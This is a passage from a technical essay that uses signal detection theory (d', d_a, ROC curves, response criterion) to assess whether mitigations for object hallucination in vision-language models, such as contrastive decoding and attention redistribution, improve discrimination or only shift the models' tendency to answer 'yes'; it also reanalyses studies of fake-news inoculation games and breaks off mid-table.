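D's evidence is the same in every row, yet d' falls from 2.02 to 1.20 as the threshold becomes laxer. If a mitigation only raised D's threshold, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.30 to 0.05, D's d' would rise from 1.41 to 1.86, and a developer would probably report better discrimination. The developer couldn't rule out a real improvement from these two operating points, because a model with equal spreads could produce the same points if its discrimination improved. If noise evidence were more variable than signal evidence, raising the threshold would instead make discrimination look worse.

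Verde, Macmillan and Rotello (2006) found that adding trials doesn't remove the bias caused by unequal spreads. This bias can also be large. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (2026) compared estimates in 11 datasets on human visual detection. The usual d' averaged 1.85, compared with 1.43 for a measure that allows for unequal spreads, and the gap was generally wider for people with stricter criteria. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* reports that studies of recognition memory consistently find unequal spreads, and Cacioli found them in all three text models tested. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a vision-language model's spreads are equal without checking.

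### Sweeping a cut-off through the margins

With an open model, the evaluator can read graded evidence directly from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers:

1. Ask each question and record the probability of every form of "yes" and "no" at the point where the answer begins. Add up the forms of each word. The Yes-No margin is the logarithm of the "yes" total divided by the "no" total.
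2. Pick a cut-off, count every question with a margin at or above it as a "yes", and calculate H and FA.
3. Repeat this with the cut-off at each margin in the data, from the highest to the lowest, and plot H against FA.
4. Join the points, starting from (0, 0), and measure the area underneath.

A margin of zero means "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so a cut-off of zero gives roughly the answers the model would normally give. Other cut-offs give the answers it would have given if it were more or less inclined to say "yes". If "yes" and "no" together have only a small share of the probability, the model was probably about to write something else, and the margin is not a reliable guide to its answer.

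Suppose a small test has four objects that are present, with margins of 3.1, 1.8, 0.4 and −0.6, and four that are absent, with margins of 0.9, −0.2, −1.5 and −2.7.

| Cut-off | H | FA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/4 | 0/4 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| −1 | 4/4 | 2/4 |

There are 16 ways to pair a present object with an absent one, and in 13 of them the present object has the larger margin. The AUC is therefore 13/16, or 0.81, the same as the area under the plotted curve. A pair with equal margins counts as half.

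The curve depends only on the order of the margins, so doubling them all does not change it. Adding the same number to every margin is equivalent to moving the cut-off, and the constant-shift control for testing mitigations is based on this equivalence. The bootstrap over photographs works for AUC just as it does for d'.

An advantage of yes/no questions is that the margin always compares the same two words. For free-text answers, Cacioli used the average log-probability of the words in the answer, which depends on fluency as well as correctness. In most conditions the models gave their own wrong answers a higher probability than the dataset's correct answers, which were often phrased differently from how the models would have phrased them.

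### The z-ROC slope and d_a

Plotting z(H) against z(FA) shows whether the spreads are equal. Let the noise evidence have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the signal evidence have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. With the threshold at k, the two rates satisfy

z(FA) = −k

z(H) = (μ − k) / σ

Replacing −k in the second equation with z(FA) gives

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(FA)

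This is a straight line, known as the z-ROC. Its slope, s, is 1/σ, the spread of the noise evidence divided by the spread of the signal evidence. Equal spreads give a slope of 1. Model D's slope is 0.6, and its line is z(H) = 1.2 + 0.6 × z(FA).

The usual d' is z(H) − z(FA), which for D equals 1.2 − 0.4 × z(FA) and so depends on the threshold. Subtracting s × z(FA) instead gives μ/σ, which is the same at every threshold. It is the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations of the signal evidence.

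The measure d_a expresses the same distance in a unit that takes both spreads into account. The unit is the square root of the average of the two variances, √((1 + σ²)/2), so d_a = μ / √((1 + σ²)/2). Substituting 1/s for σ, and (z(H) − s × z(FA))/s for μ, gives

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(FA))

For D this is 1.213 × 1.2, or 1.46, in every row of the table. When s is 1, d_a equals d'.

The link to AUC follows from the same quantities. Take one signal trial and one noise trial at random and subtract the noise evidence from the signal evidence. The difference has a mean of μ and a variance of 1 + σ², so the chance that it is positive is

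AUC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)) = Φ(d_a / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. D's AUC is 0.85.

Published formulas for d_a need checking. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, which follows a standard textbook, multiplies z(FA) by s, as above. Cacioli's paper multiplies z(H) by s instead, which is wrong because it defines s as the noise spread divided by the signal spread. The formula would be correct if s were the inverse of that ratio. For D, with s = 0.6, the printed formula gives values from 0.87 to 2.47, depending on the threshold.

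To estimate s, the evaluator chooses perhaps 10 to 20 cut-offs, leaves out any with a rate of 0 or 1, and fits a line to the z values. A better method is to fit the two bell curves by maximum likelihood, which statistical software can do, because both H and FA contain sampling error. The cut-offs should divide the questions into groups of equal size. Cacioli first used evenly spaced cut-offs, which left some groups nearly empty. Changing to equal groups altered d_a by 0.45 on average for one model, Mistral-7B.

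*Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* describes calculating d' at every cut-off to see whether it stays the same, a quick check that needs no fitting. d' stayed the same for one of the two listeners whose curves the paper plots, but not for the other.

A slope below 1 doesn't prove that individual signal trials are noisier. Rabe, Lindsay and Kliegl (2021), in *ROC Asymmetry Is Not Diagnostic of Unequal Residual Variance*, proved that pooling items with different values of d' and c can produce the same lopsided curve, even when the spreads are equal for every item. POPE pools 80 object categories, some of which are surely harder than others. The slope is still needed to describe the pooled curve, but it doesn't by itself show how the model processes each image.

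### What each measure assumes

| Measure | What it requires | Assumption about the evidence | Value for model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| H − FA | One operating point | The ROC curve is a straight line parallel to the diagonal | 0.38 to 0.57 |
| d' | One operating point | Bell curves with equal spreads | 1.20 to 2.02 |
| d_a | One operating point and the slope | Bell curves with any spreads | 1.46 |
| AUC | The whole curve | No particular shape | 0.85 |

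Wixted points out that any measure calculated from a single pair of rates implies a theory, even if its users regard it as theory-free. H − FA involves no bell curves, but it is constant only along a straight line, and curves from real data are usually bowed. On a balanced test, it also carries the same information as accuracy.

AUC requires the fewest assumptions, so it should be the main measure when the evaluator has graded evidence. Comparing it with d_a helps check the bell-curve assumption. In Cacioli's data on trivia questions, at a temperature of 1.0, d_a was 1.97 for Mistral-7B and 1.39 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better. But the AUCs were in the opposite order, at 0.71 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama. If the bell-curve model fitted, a d_a of 1.97 would correspond to an AUC of 0.92. Cacioli warns that the nearly empty groups inflated Mistral's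 d_a, but even the lowest corrected estimate, 1.45, implies an AUC of 0.85, well above the observed 0.71. The AUC ranking is more trustworthy here, so the claim that Mistral discriminates better looks doubtful.

AUC has a different weakness. It averages over thresholds nobody would use. A model with equal spreads and a d' of 1.46 has the same AUC as D. At a false-alarm rate of 0.02, D confirms 49% of the objects that are present and the other model only 27%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.50, the other model confirms 93% and D 88%. Their curves cross, so neither model is better at every false-alarm rate. A developer who wants very few hallucinations should prefer D, but would have to look at the left end of the curves to see this.

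### When a model returns only text

Some commercial models don't reveal the probabilities of their answers, so the evaluator has to get graded evidence in another way.

The easiest method is to ask the model for its confidence. The model answers "yes" or "no" and rates its answer as a guess, fairly sure or certain, which gives six levels from a certain "no" to a certain "yes". Each of the five boundaries between levels is a cut-off that gives one operating point between the corners of the graph. Psychologists routinely draw ROC curves for people this way. However, a model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to its evidence. Cacioli cites a study by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence that models expressed in words. A low AUC from stated confidence could therefore mean that the model discriminates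 badly or only that it reports its confidence badly. The curve will also have few useful points if the model rates nearly every answer as certain.

In repeated sampling, the evaluator asks each question, say, 20 times with the temperature above zero, and uses the share of "yes" answers as the evidence instead of the model's description of itself. At a temperature of 1, this share estimates the probability of "yes", so its log-odds estimate the margin. The method requires 20 times as many answers and works poorly when the model is confident. Questions with a "yes" probability of 0.99 and 0.9999 have margins of 4.6 and 9.2, but both would usually produce 20 "yes" answers out of 20. With many such ties, the evaluator can't set a very strict cut-off, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to have almost no hallucinations.

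A third way is to change the instructions. One prompt might tell the model to say "yes" only if it is certain, another might be neutral, and a third might tell it to say "yes" if there is any chance the object is there. Each prompt gives one operating point. Wixted describes the same procedure for people, who take three memory tests under conservative, neutral and liberal instructions.

These points belong on one curve only if the prompts change the model's threshold without changing its evidence, and the prompts may change both. When Cacioli told two text models to be conservative, they declined 8% and 11% of the questions and their criterion moved by at most 0.11, while d_a fell by 0.11 to 0.25. The prompt seems to have disrupted the models' answers more than it shifted their threshold. With an open model, the evaluator can check for such disruption by drawing a separate margin curve under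 each prompt. If the curves coincide, the prompts changed only the threshold.

The evaluator can also avoid the threshold altogether by naming one object that is in the picture and one that isn't, and asking the model which of them is there. Wixted recommends this forced choice for researchers who want to measure performance without arguing about theory, since the participant only has to pick the option with the stronger evidence. The share of correct choices then estimates the AUC. Models may favour whichever option comes first, so each pair should appear in both orders. However, a forced choice doesn't measure how readily the model hallucinates when a user asks about a single object.

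### The dispute over fake-news games

Research on people has shown how much a conclusion can depend on this analysis. *Bad News* is a browser game, played more than a million times, in which players build an audience using six misinformation techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about COVID-19. Both are meant to "inoculate" players against fake news. In studies by the games' proponents, people rated headlines from 1 to 7 for reliability or manipulativeness before and after playing. Players trusted fake headlines less afterwards, and the proponents concluded that the games had made them better at spotting misinformation.

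Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these papers. The 17,867 participants were in eight groups that had played one of the games and five control groups that had played Tetris or no game. The reanalysis treated true headlines as signal trials and fake headlines as noise trials, and used each point on the rating scale as a cut-off. At a cut-off of 4, for example, the hit rate was the share of true headlines rated 4 or higher, and the false-alarm rate was the share of fake headlines rated 4 or higher. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then calculated each participant's AUC and an index of response bias that, like c, is positive for conservative responding.

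| Average change after playing, in standard deviations | Game | Control | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | +0.17 | +0.09 | 0.61 |
| Conservative response bias | +0.57 | +0.16 | 0.01 |

AUC rose among people who played the game, but not significantly more than among people who hadn't. The players' bias changed much more than the control groups' did. In one experiment, the players' AUC was 0.88 both before and after the game, while their bias index went from −0.16 to +0.14. The players had become more sceptical of all news, including true headlines.

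Some of the original studies left true headlines out of their main analysis. But even those that included them could go wrong by treating a larger fall in trust for fake headlines than for true ones as evidence of better discrimination. On a bowed curve, a change of threshold alone can produce that difference. When model D's threshold rises from 0 to 0.52, its false-alarm rate drops by 20 percentage points and its hit rate by only 7. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024) made the same objection to comparing differences in average ratings and recommended AUC instead.

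The choice of headlines can also affect measured discrimination. In the largest study, the AUC rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the true headlines being so well known that scepticism could hardly affect how people judged them, while the fake ones were invented and ambiguous. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) also found more bias but no better discrimination. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, they warn that a certain mix of headlines could make a pure shift in bias look like a benefit.

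A more conservative bias could mean that players demanded more evidence before trusting a headline, or that they saw less evidence of truth in every headline. The ratings can't show which happened. The same ambiguity applies to language models.

One later study, of 1,002 people in India, didn't fit the pattern. In the reanalysis, their AUC rose by 0.45 standard deviations after they played *Bad News*. However, the study had no control group, and everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the two sets for half of them. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Their sample was too small to detect a very small improvement, and each test had only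 two true headlines.

The games' proponents have replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination without increasing response bias. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, considers this strong evidence but notes that all the data came from the research group's own experiments. If those experiments shared a flaw, such as fake headlines that were unrealistically easy to recognise after training, combining them wouldn't remove it. Some of the sceptical results came from independent laboratories, so it remains unsettled whether the games improve discrimination.

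## Testing a mitigation on yes/no object questions

A mitigation improves discrimination only if it moves the model to an operating point that changing the original model's threshold could not reach. With an open model, an evaluator can check this by plotting the unmodified model's ROC curve and seeing whether the mitigated model falls above it. Contrastive decoding, a widely used family of mitigations, does badly on this test in the one model that researchers have examined closely. Much of its reported gain comes from a lower threshold and a weak baseline.

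### Comparing one point with a whole curve

The test needs the same questions for both versions of the model:

1. Record the unmodified model's Yes-No margin on every question and draw its ROC curve.
2. Ask the mitigated model the same questions and calculate its H and FA.
3. Read off the curve the hit rate that the unmodified model would have at the mitigated model's false-alarm rate.
4. Subtract this from the mitigated model's hit rate. A positive difference is a real gain, a negative one is a loss, and a difference near zero means that only the threshold has moved.
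5. Repeat the calculation on bootstrap samples of the photographs, redrawing the curve each time, to get a confidence interval for the difference.

Suppose a mitigation cuts the false-alarm rate of model D, the invented model with unequal spreads, from 0.30 to 0.05. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05, D's own curve has a hit rate of 0.58. If the mitigated model also had a hit rate of 0.58, the mitigation would have only shifted the threshold, even though d' would rise. A hit rate of 0.65 would be a real gain of seven points over the curve, and 0.50 would be a loss of eight.

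If the mitigated model also provides margins, its whole curve is worth drawing too, because the two curves may cross. The mitigation would then help at some thresholds and hurt at others.

Separating discrimination from response bias requires hit rates. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an intervention on selected internal circuits cut the hallucination rate of InternVL3-8B, an open model, by 10 percentage points (64% in relative terms) on POPE's adversarial version. That drop alone could reflect better discrimination, worse discrimination or only a shift in the model's threshold for answering "yes". On AMBER, another hallucination test, the paper used only questions whose correct answer is "no", so a hit rate can't be calculated.

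The gain from a mitigation can also depend on how biased the model was to begin with. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) describes flipping a model's answer when a hallucination detector flags it. The net gain on POPE's adversarial version was close to zero for the four main models. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 improved much more overall, but the paper treats their gains as recovery from a strong bias towards "yes".

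### How contrastive decoding changes an answer

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice on each question, once normally and once with part of the input degraded. The degraded run is supposed to bring out answers based on learned associations, for instance that kitchens contain refrigerators. Subtracting its output from the normal run's output should leave what the model gets from the picture.

Before choosing a word, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, replaced this score with

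new score = (1 + α) × original score − α × degraded score

where α sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. On a yes/no question only the difference between the two answers matters, so the formula becomes

new margin = original margin + α × (original margin − degraded margin)

Suppose a model is asked about a refrigerator that isn't in the picture, and it favors "yes" by a margin of +0.5. If the margin rises to +2 when the picture is heavily degraded, then with α = 1 the corrected margin is 0.5 + (0.5 − 2) = −1, and the model correctly answers "no". But if the margin falls to −2 when the picture is degraded, the corrected margin is 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = +3, so the correction makes the hallucination worse.

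The three best-known variants differ in what they degrade:

- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds random noise to the image.
- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image and puts a misleading instruction before the question.
- Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps both, but after the early layers of the network it discards all but the image tokens that received the least attention.

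Leng and colleagues had some evidence for their choice of noise. When they asked about a black banana, the probability of "black" fell as the noise increased, and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". Models were also more prone to hallucinate common objects when the images were noisy.

On POPE's questions, however, noise made LLaVA-1.5-7B answer "yes" less often. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, gave the model noisy images and looked at its answers before any subtraction. On the random version with COCO photographs, the share of "yes" answers fell from 39.2% to 28.2% and accuracy from 87.1% to 76.7%. By the conversion formulas for balanced tests, the hit rate dropped from 0.76 to 0.55 and the false-alarm rate from 0.021 to 0.015. The model missed more real objects but did not report more absent ones. Subtracting a run that leans towards "no" pushes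 the final answer towards "yes", even though the method is meant to reduce hallucination.

### A lower threshold with the same evidence

Yin and colleagues compared VCD with greedy decoding, in which the model always gives its most probable answer. They also built two methods that were not meant to reduce hallucination. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other, output layer modification (OLM), changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close.

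OLM is useful because it is almost purely a threshold change. If "yes" and "no" share almost all the probability, then switching to "yes" when their probabilities differ by less than 0.4 is the same as answering "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.3. OLM's operating points therefore lie on or very close to the unmodified model's ROC curve.

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two sets of POPE questions. GQA is another collection of photographs. Yin and colleagues published the accuracies and yes-rates, and the last four columns are calculated from them.

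| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Yes-rate | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 0.763 | 0.021 | 2.75 | +0.66 |
| | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 0.850 | 0.078 | 2.46 | +0.19 |
| | OLM | 89.6% | 44.2% | 0.838 | 0.046 | 2.67 | +0.35 |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 0.849 | 0.231 | 1.77 | −0.15 |
| | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 0.913 | 0.353 | 1.74 | −0.49 |
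| | OLM | 76.4% | 65.9% | 0.923 | 0.395 | 1.69 | −0.58 |

VCD lowered the criterion on both sets, making the model more likely to answer "yes". On COCO, the model had answered "yes" too rarely, so accuracy rose even though the model hallucinated nearly four times as often as before. On GQA, it had already answered "yes" slightly too often, and accuracy fell.

The drop in d' on COCO, from 2.75 to 2.46, suggests lost discrimination, but the two operating points alone can't establish it because a single ROC curve with a z-ROC slope of 0.52 would pass through both. A slope of 0.52 means that the evidence varies about twice as much for present objects as for absent ones.

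OLM provides a third point. The line through greedy decoding and OLM has a slope of 0.77, and extending it to VCD's false-alarm rate gives a hit rate of about 0.88, compared with VCD's 0.85. So VCD may be a little below the old curve, although this relies on extrapolating from two points. On GQA, VCD lies between greedy decoding and OLM, so no extrapolation is needed. The line between them gives a hit rate of 0.909 at VCD's false-alarm rate, close to VCD's 0.913, which means that VCD only shifts the threshold on GQA.

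OLM was more accurate than VCD for all three models on all three versions of POPE on COCO. The prompt "Answer Yes if possible" also did well, raising LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.2% on the random version. OLM, the prompt and VCD all stopped working where the model's yes and no answers were already balanced. On the adversarial questions from another collection, A-OKVQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 78.8% with greedy decoding, 75.5% with VCD and 75.0% with OLM.

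### The weak baseline in the original comparison

Leng and colleagues reported much larger gains than these. On the random COCO questions, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7%. Their baseline was direct sampling, in which a model that assigns "yes" a probability of 30% outputs "yes" three times in ten.

Sampling makes discrimination worse. Choosing an answer at random according to its probability is mathematically the same as adding a random number to the Yes-No margin and applying a threshold of zero. This number has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.8 log-odds. It widens the evidence curves for both present and absent objects, so they overlap more. Any method that makes sampling less random will therefore raise d' even if the model extracts no new information from the image.

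All three contrastive methods include such a step, called the adaptive plausibility constraint. Before sampling, it removes every word whose probability is less than a set fraction (usually a tenth) of the most probable word's. Leng and colleagues added it to stop the subtraction from promoting absurd words. In a yes/no question, it removes the less likely answer if its probability is below about 9%. Yin and colleagues give an example in which the model gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% when asked about a cell phone that wasn't there. Plain sampling would wrongly answer "yes" about once in eleven tries, but with the constraint the model always answers "no".

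They then applied the constraint without any contrast. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random COCO questions, the published accuracies and yes-rates give:

| Decoding | Accuracy | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6% | 0.734 | 0.062 | 2.16 | +0.46 |
| Sampling with the constraint | 85.4% | 0.752 | 0.044 | 2.39 | +0.51 |
| Sampling with VCD and the constraint | 87.8% | 0.842 | 0.086 | 2.37 | +0.18 |
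| Greedy, unmodified | 87.1% | 0.763 | 0.021 | 2.75 | +0.66 |

The constraint accounts for the whole rise in d', and VCD's subtraction then lowers the threshold. Greedy decoding, which needs no extra computation, has a higher d' than any of the sampled versions.

On the adversarial GQA questions with sampling, d' is higher for VCD (1.58) than for the constraint alone (1.45). This is likely because VCD doubles the original margin before subtracting, which makes sampling even less random. Greedy decoding without VCD reaches 1.77 on the same questions, so there is still no sign that the contrast supplied new evidence.

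One of the original results is harder to dismiss. For InstructBLIP on the random COCO questions, the precision and recall that Leng and colleagues report imply that the false-alarm rate fell from 0.178 to 0.103 while the hit rate stayed at 0.79. This raises d' from 1.74 to 2.08, and it isn't a shift towards "yes". Less random sampling and a slightly higher threshold could together produce the same pattern, but checking that would require InstructBLIP's greedy results or its margins, and Yin and colleagues did not test InstructBLIP.

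### Does the correction know which answers are wrong?

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 COCO questions and recorded how far each mitigation method moved the margin on each question.

They split the model's "yes" answers into hallucinations and correct answers. A useful correction should push hallucinations towards "no" more strongly than it pushes correct answers. They measured this with an AUC, the chance that a random hallucination gets a stronger push towards "no" than a random correct "yes". An AUC of 0.5 means the correction is unrelated to whether the answer is wrong.

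| Method | Selectivity AUC | Mean shift on hallucinations | Mean shift on correct "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

The confidence interval for VCD's correction runs from 0.49 to 0.55, so the correction is not measurably better than chance at identifying hallucinations. It moved 96.5% of hallucinations further towards "yes".

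An AUC near 0.5 could also mean that the test is too insensitive to detect a selective effect. To rule this out, Bendre and colleagues built an oracle correction. They trained a simple classifier to estimate from the model's internal activations whether the object was present, and pushed the margin towards "no" when it probably wasn't. This correction scored about 0.89 on the same test. They then mixed smaller and smaller amounts of selective correction into VCD's shifts. The test could still detect an average push of 0.15 log-odds, while VCD's own shifts averaged 3.64, about 24 times as much. If even a modest part of VCD's effect had selectively targeted hallucinations, the test would have detected it.

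SID's result deserves more credit than Bendre and colleagues give it. SID pushed correct answers 1.5 log-odds further towards "yes" than hallucinations, which is evidence of discrimination. Bendre and colleagues discount its AUC of 0.691 because SID pushes both groups towards "yes", but the push that both groups share is bias, and a stricter threshold could cancel it. They also note that hallucination status explains less than 3% of the variation in SID's shifts. That percentage is bound to be small because only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinations.

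The selectivity test also leaves out questions that the model had answered "no", and VCD mostly changes those answers. A correction could fail to reduce hallucinations but still be good at recovering objects the model had missed. Evaluating VCD and SID therefore requires a test that covers every question.

### Adding one constant to every margin

The constant-shift control tests whether a method's corrections do more than move the cut-off between "yes" and "no". The evaluator replaces the corrections with one fixed number, b, and answers "yes" when the original margin plus b is above zero. Since this only moves the cut-off, varying b traces the unmodified model's ROC curve. The constant contains no information about any image, so if it does as well as the method, the differences between the method's corrections from one question to the next did not improve its results.

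Bendre and colleagues tried two constants for each method: the method's average shift over all 9,000 questions and the constant that gave the highest accuracy.

| Method | Greedy accuracy | Method's accuracy | Accuracy with its mean shift | Accuracy with the best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.49% | 85.04% | 86.48% (b = +1.23) | 86.86% (b = +0.84) |
| ICD | 85.47% | 85.04% | 84.93% (b = −0.25) | 86.89% (b = +0.86) |
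| SID | 85.47% | 85.89% | 86.43% (b = +0.63) | 86.89% (b = +0.86) |

A constant of +0.84 is equivalent to answering "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds 30%. This rule beat SID, the best contrastive method, by about one percentage point. The result also agrees with the OLM experiment, in which the same model's accuracy averaged 86.8% over the three COCO versions.

Bendre and colleagues chose the best constant using the answers to the test questions, which gave it an unfair advantage. A single number chosen using 9,000 questions can overfit only slightly, but it suits this particular mix of questions. On the adversarial GQA questions, where the model already answers "yes" too often, a positive constant would lower accuracy. Choosing b on separate photographs would make the comparison fair.

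The mean-shift comparison doesn't have this problem, because calculating an average shift requires no labels. VCD scored 85.04%, and replacing its individual corrections with their average raised accuracy to 86.48%. The variation in VCD's corrections therefore led to about 130 fewer correct answers. SID also did better with its average shift, which suggests that its partial selectivity had no practical use. For ICD, the two accuracies are almost equal.

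Accuracy still gives only a rough comparison, since a method and its mean shift may produce different yes-rates. To turn the control into the ROC test described above, an evaluator repeating the experiment should choose the constant that gives the same false-alarm rate as the method and compare hit rates.

Bendre and colleagues ran caption experiments on three models but analysed yes/no answers only for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO. There is less evidence from newer models, and it doesn't favour VCD. *When Images Speak Louder* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that VCD lowered InternVL-2.5's overall POPE score below 89.0, its result without VCD.

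### Redistributing attention to reduce yes-bias

Some mitigations explicitly target response bias. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) changed the attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes as the model processes it. Vision-language models give much of their attention to the text before the image, such as a start marker and general instructions. In the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers, the researchers set the attention to this text to zero and redistributed it to the image and the question, in proportion to the attention each already had.

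The intervention raised accuracy on five of the six paired tests and on POPE's adversarial version. It lowered accuracy on MME and on POPE's other two versions. The values of d' and c below are calculated from the published accuracies and yes-rates:

| Test | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 45.6% → 53.3% | 0.22 → 0.26 | −1.30 → −0.27 |
| NaturalBench | 60.2% → 66.0% | 1.05 → 0.93 | −1.21 → −0.48 |
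| SugarCrepe | 57.5% → 62.8% | 1.61 → 1.55 | −1.82 → −1.39 |
| Winoground | 53.4% → 57.9% | 0.84 → 0.51 | −1.82 → −0.71 |
| BEAF | 83.7% → 88.4% | 2.21 → 2.30 | −0.28 → +0.28 |
| POPE, adversarial | 82.2% → 85.1% | 1.94 → 2.12 | −0.32 → +0.20 |
| POPE, random | 90.4% → 88.7% | 2.61 → 2.70 | +0.02 → +0.48 |
| MME | 79.0% → 72.8% | 1.67 → 1.59 | +0.28 → +0.75 |

The criterion rose on every test, while d' changed only slightly, rising on some tests and falling on others. The largest change in d' was a fall on Winoground, where the starting value is imprecise because the original hit rate was 0.99. On HallusionBench, the model hardly distinguished true statements from false ones before or after the intervention. Its accuracy rose by nearly eight points because it answered "yes" less often.

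Chan and colleagues explain the pattern by the type of task. In their view, attention to the opening text encourages a coarse reading of the input, which is good enough for MME's questions about landmarks and films but not for tests that depend on fine detail. The criterion explains the pattern more simply, since accuracy rose wherever the model had been too willing to say "yes" and fell where it had been balanced or already conservative. Their account may still be right about what happens inside the network, where the intervention did make image and text representations less similar, but it isn't needed to explain the changes in accuracy.

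The small increases in d' on POPE could be real gains or the effect of unequal spreads. The OLM results help distinguish the two because they concern the same model and the same type of questions. On the random COCO questions, the line through the greedy decoding and OLM results gives a hit rate of 0.808 at the redistributed model's false-alarm rate of 0.033, and the observed hit rate was 0.807. Even Chan and colleagues' unmodified baseline, which answered "yes" far more often than Yin and colleagues' did, fits the line, with a hit rate of 0.901 against an expected 0.897. The two studies used different set-ups, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that redistribution moved LLaVA-1.5-7B along its existing curve.

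The method works as a remedy for yes-bias. A developer could probably get the same benefit by adding a negative constant to the margins, and could then choose the constant's size.

### Isolating the relevant evidence in sound and video

The clearest case of improved discrimination comes from models that process sound and video together. Ra, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation*, noticed that a model may recognise a violin from the sound alone, then become less confident when it is also given a video of a guitar. Their method, RED, tries to restore the evidence relevant to the question.

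RED first gives the model only the text of the question and asks whether answering requires sound, video, both, the relation between them, or neither. For a question about sound, it then calculates

new margin = full margin + (margin with sound only − margin with neither)

The full margin comes from a normal run with both sound and video, and the other two margins come from extra runs. RED is therefore also a form of contrastive decoding, but it adds what the sound contributes beyond the question's wording. VCD subtracts a run on a noisy picture. The picture still contains part of the evidence about the object, so the subtraction cancels some of that evidence.

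Averaged over the tests, RED raised the hit rate from 78.8% to 84.7% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 23.6% to 19.3%. These averages correspond to d' rising from about 1.52 to 1.89, while c barely changes, from −0.04 to −0.08. Moving one threshold cannot produce both more hits and fewer false alarms. Ra and colleagues also ran the curve test, sweeping the unmodified model's threshold over the same questions, and no setting reached RED's hit rate at RED's false-alarm rate.

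The comparison may favour RED because it effectively gives each type of question its own threshold. RED subtracts an average score, estimated from 100 unlabelled questions, and uses a different average for each type. In the sweep, the unmodified model had only one threshold for all questions. Several well-chosen thresholds can produce better results than a single one even when the evidence is no better.

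The loophole probably doesn't explain much of the gain. On CMM, a test of hallucination across sound, video and language, RED raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 82.2% to 89.2%. Without the averages, accuracy still reached 87.3%, and AUC was 95.4% instead of 95.5%, so about two of the seven points came from better-placed thresholds. The other two models gained nearly three points each and kept almost all of that gain without the averages. When Ra and colleagues assigned the wrong type of evidence to each question, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was 82.1%, no better than without RED.

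They also swapped the soundtracks of videos so that the right answer to a question about sound changed. Averaged over the three models, the share of original and swapped pairs with both answers right rose from 28.0% to 58.3% with the mitigation. When they swapped the video instead, which should have made no difference, the share of answers that changed fell from 26.3% to 9.2%. Both results would be expected if the models were making better use of the sound.

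The three models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the results concern conflicts between sound and video. A model given a still photograph has no second sensory input to isolate, so RED's success doesn't show that contrastive decoding can be fixed for POPE. In the same experiments, VCD, adapted to sound and video, slightly lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on CMM, to 81.7%.

### Checking answers with an object detector

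A second system can also provide new evidence. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that corrects a model's answer after it is written. The method picks out the objects mentioned in the answer, writes questions about them, uses other vision models to answer those questions from the image, turns the findings into statements and rewrites the original answer to agree with them. RelCheck, the correction method that Patil and colleagues applied to the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, adds information about how objects are arranged. It compares the positions of the boxes that an object detector draws and uses a separate model to recognise relations such as "holding" or "wearing".

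Patil and colleagues also built their own version of Woodpecker with the same detector. Their precision and recall figures give these operating points on POPE, with 500 questions per version:

| Version | System | Accuracy | H | FA | d' | c |
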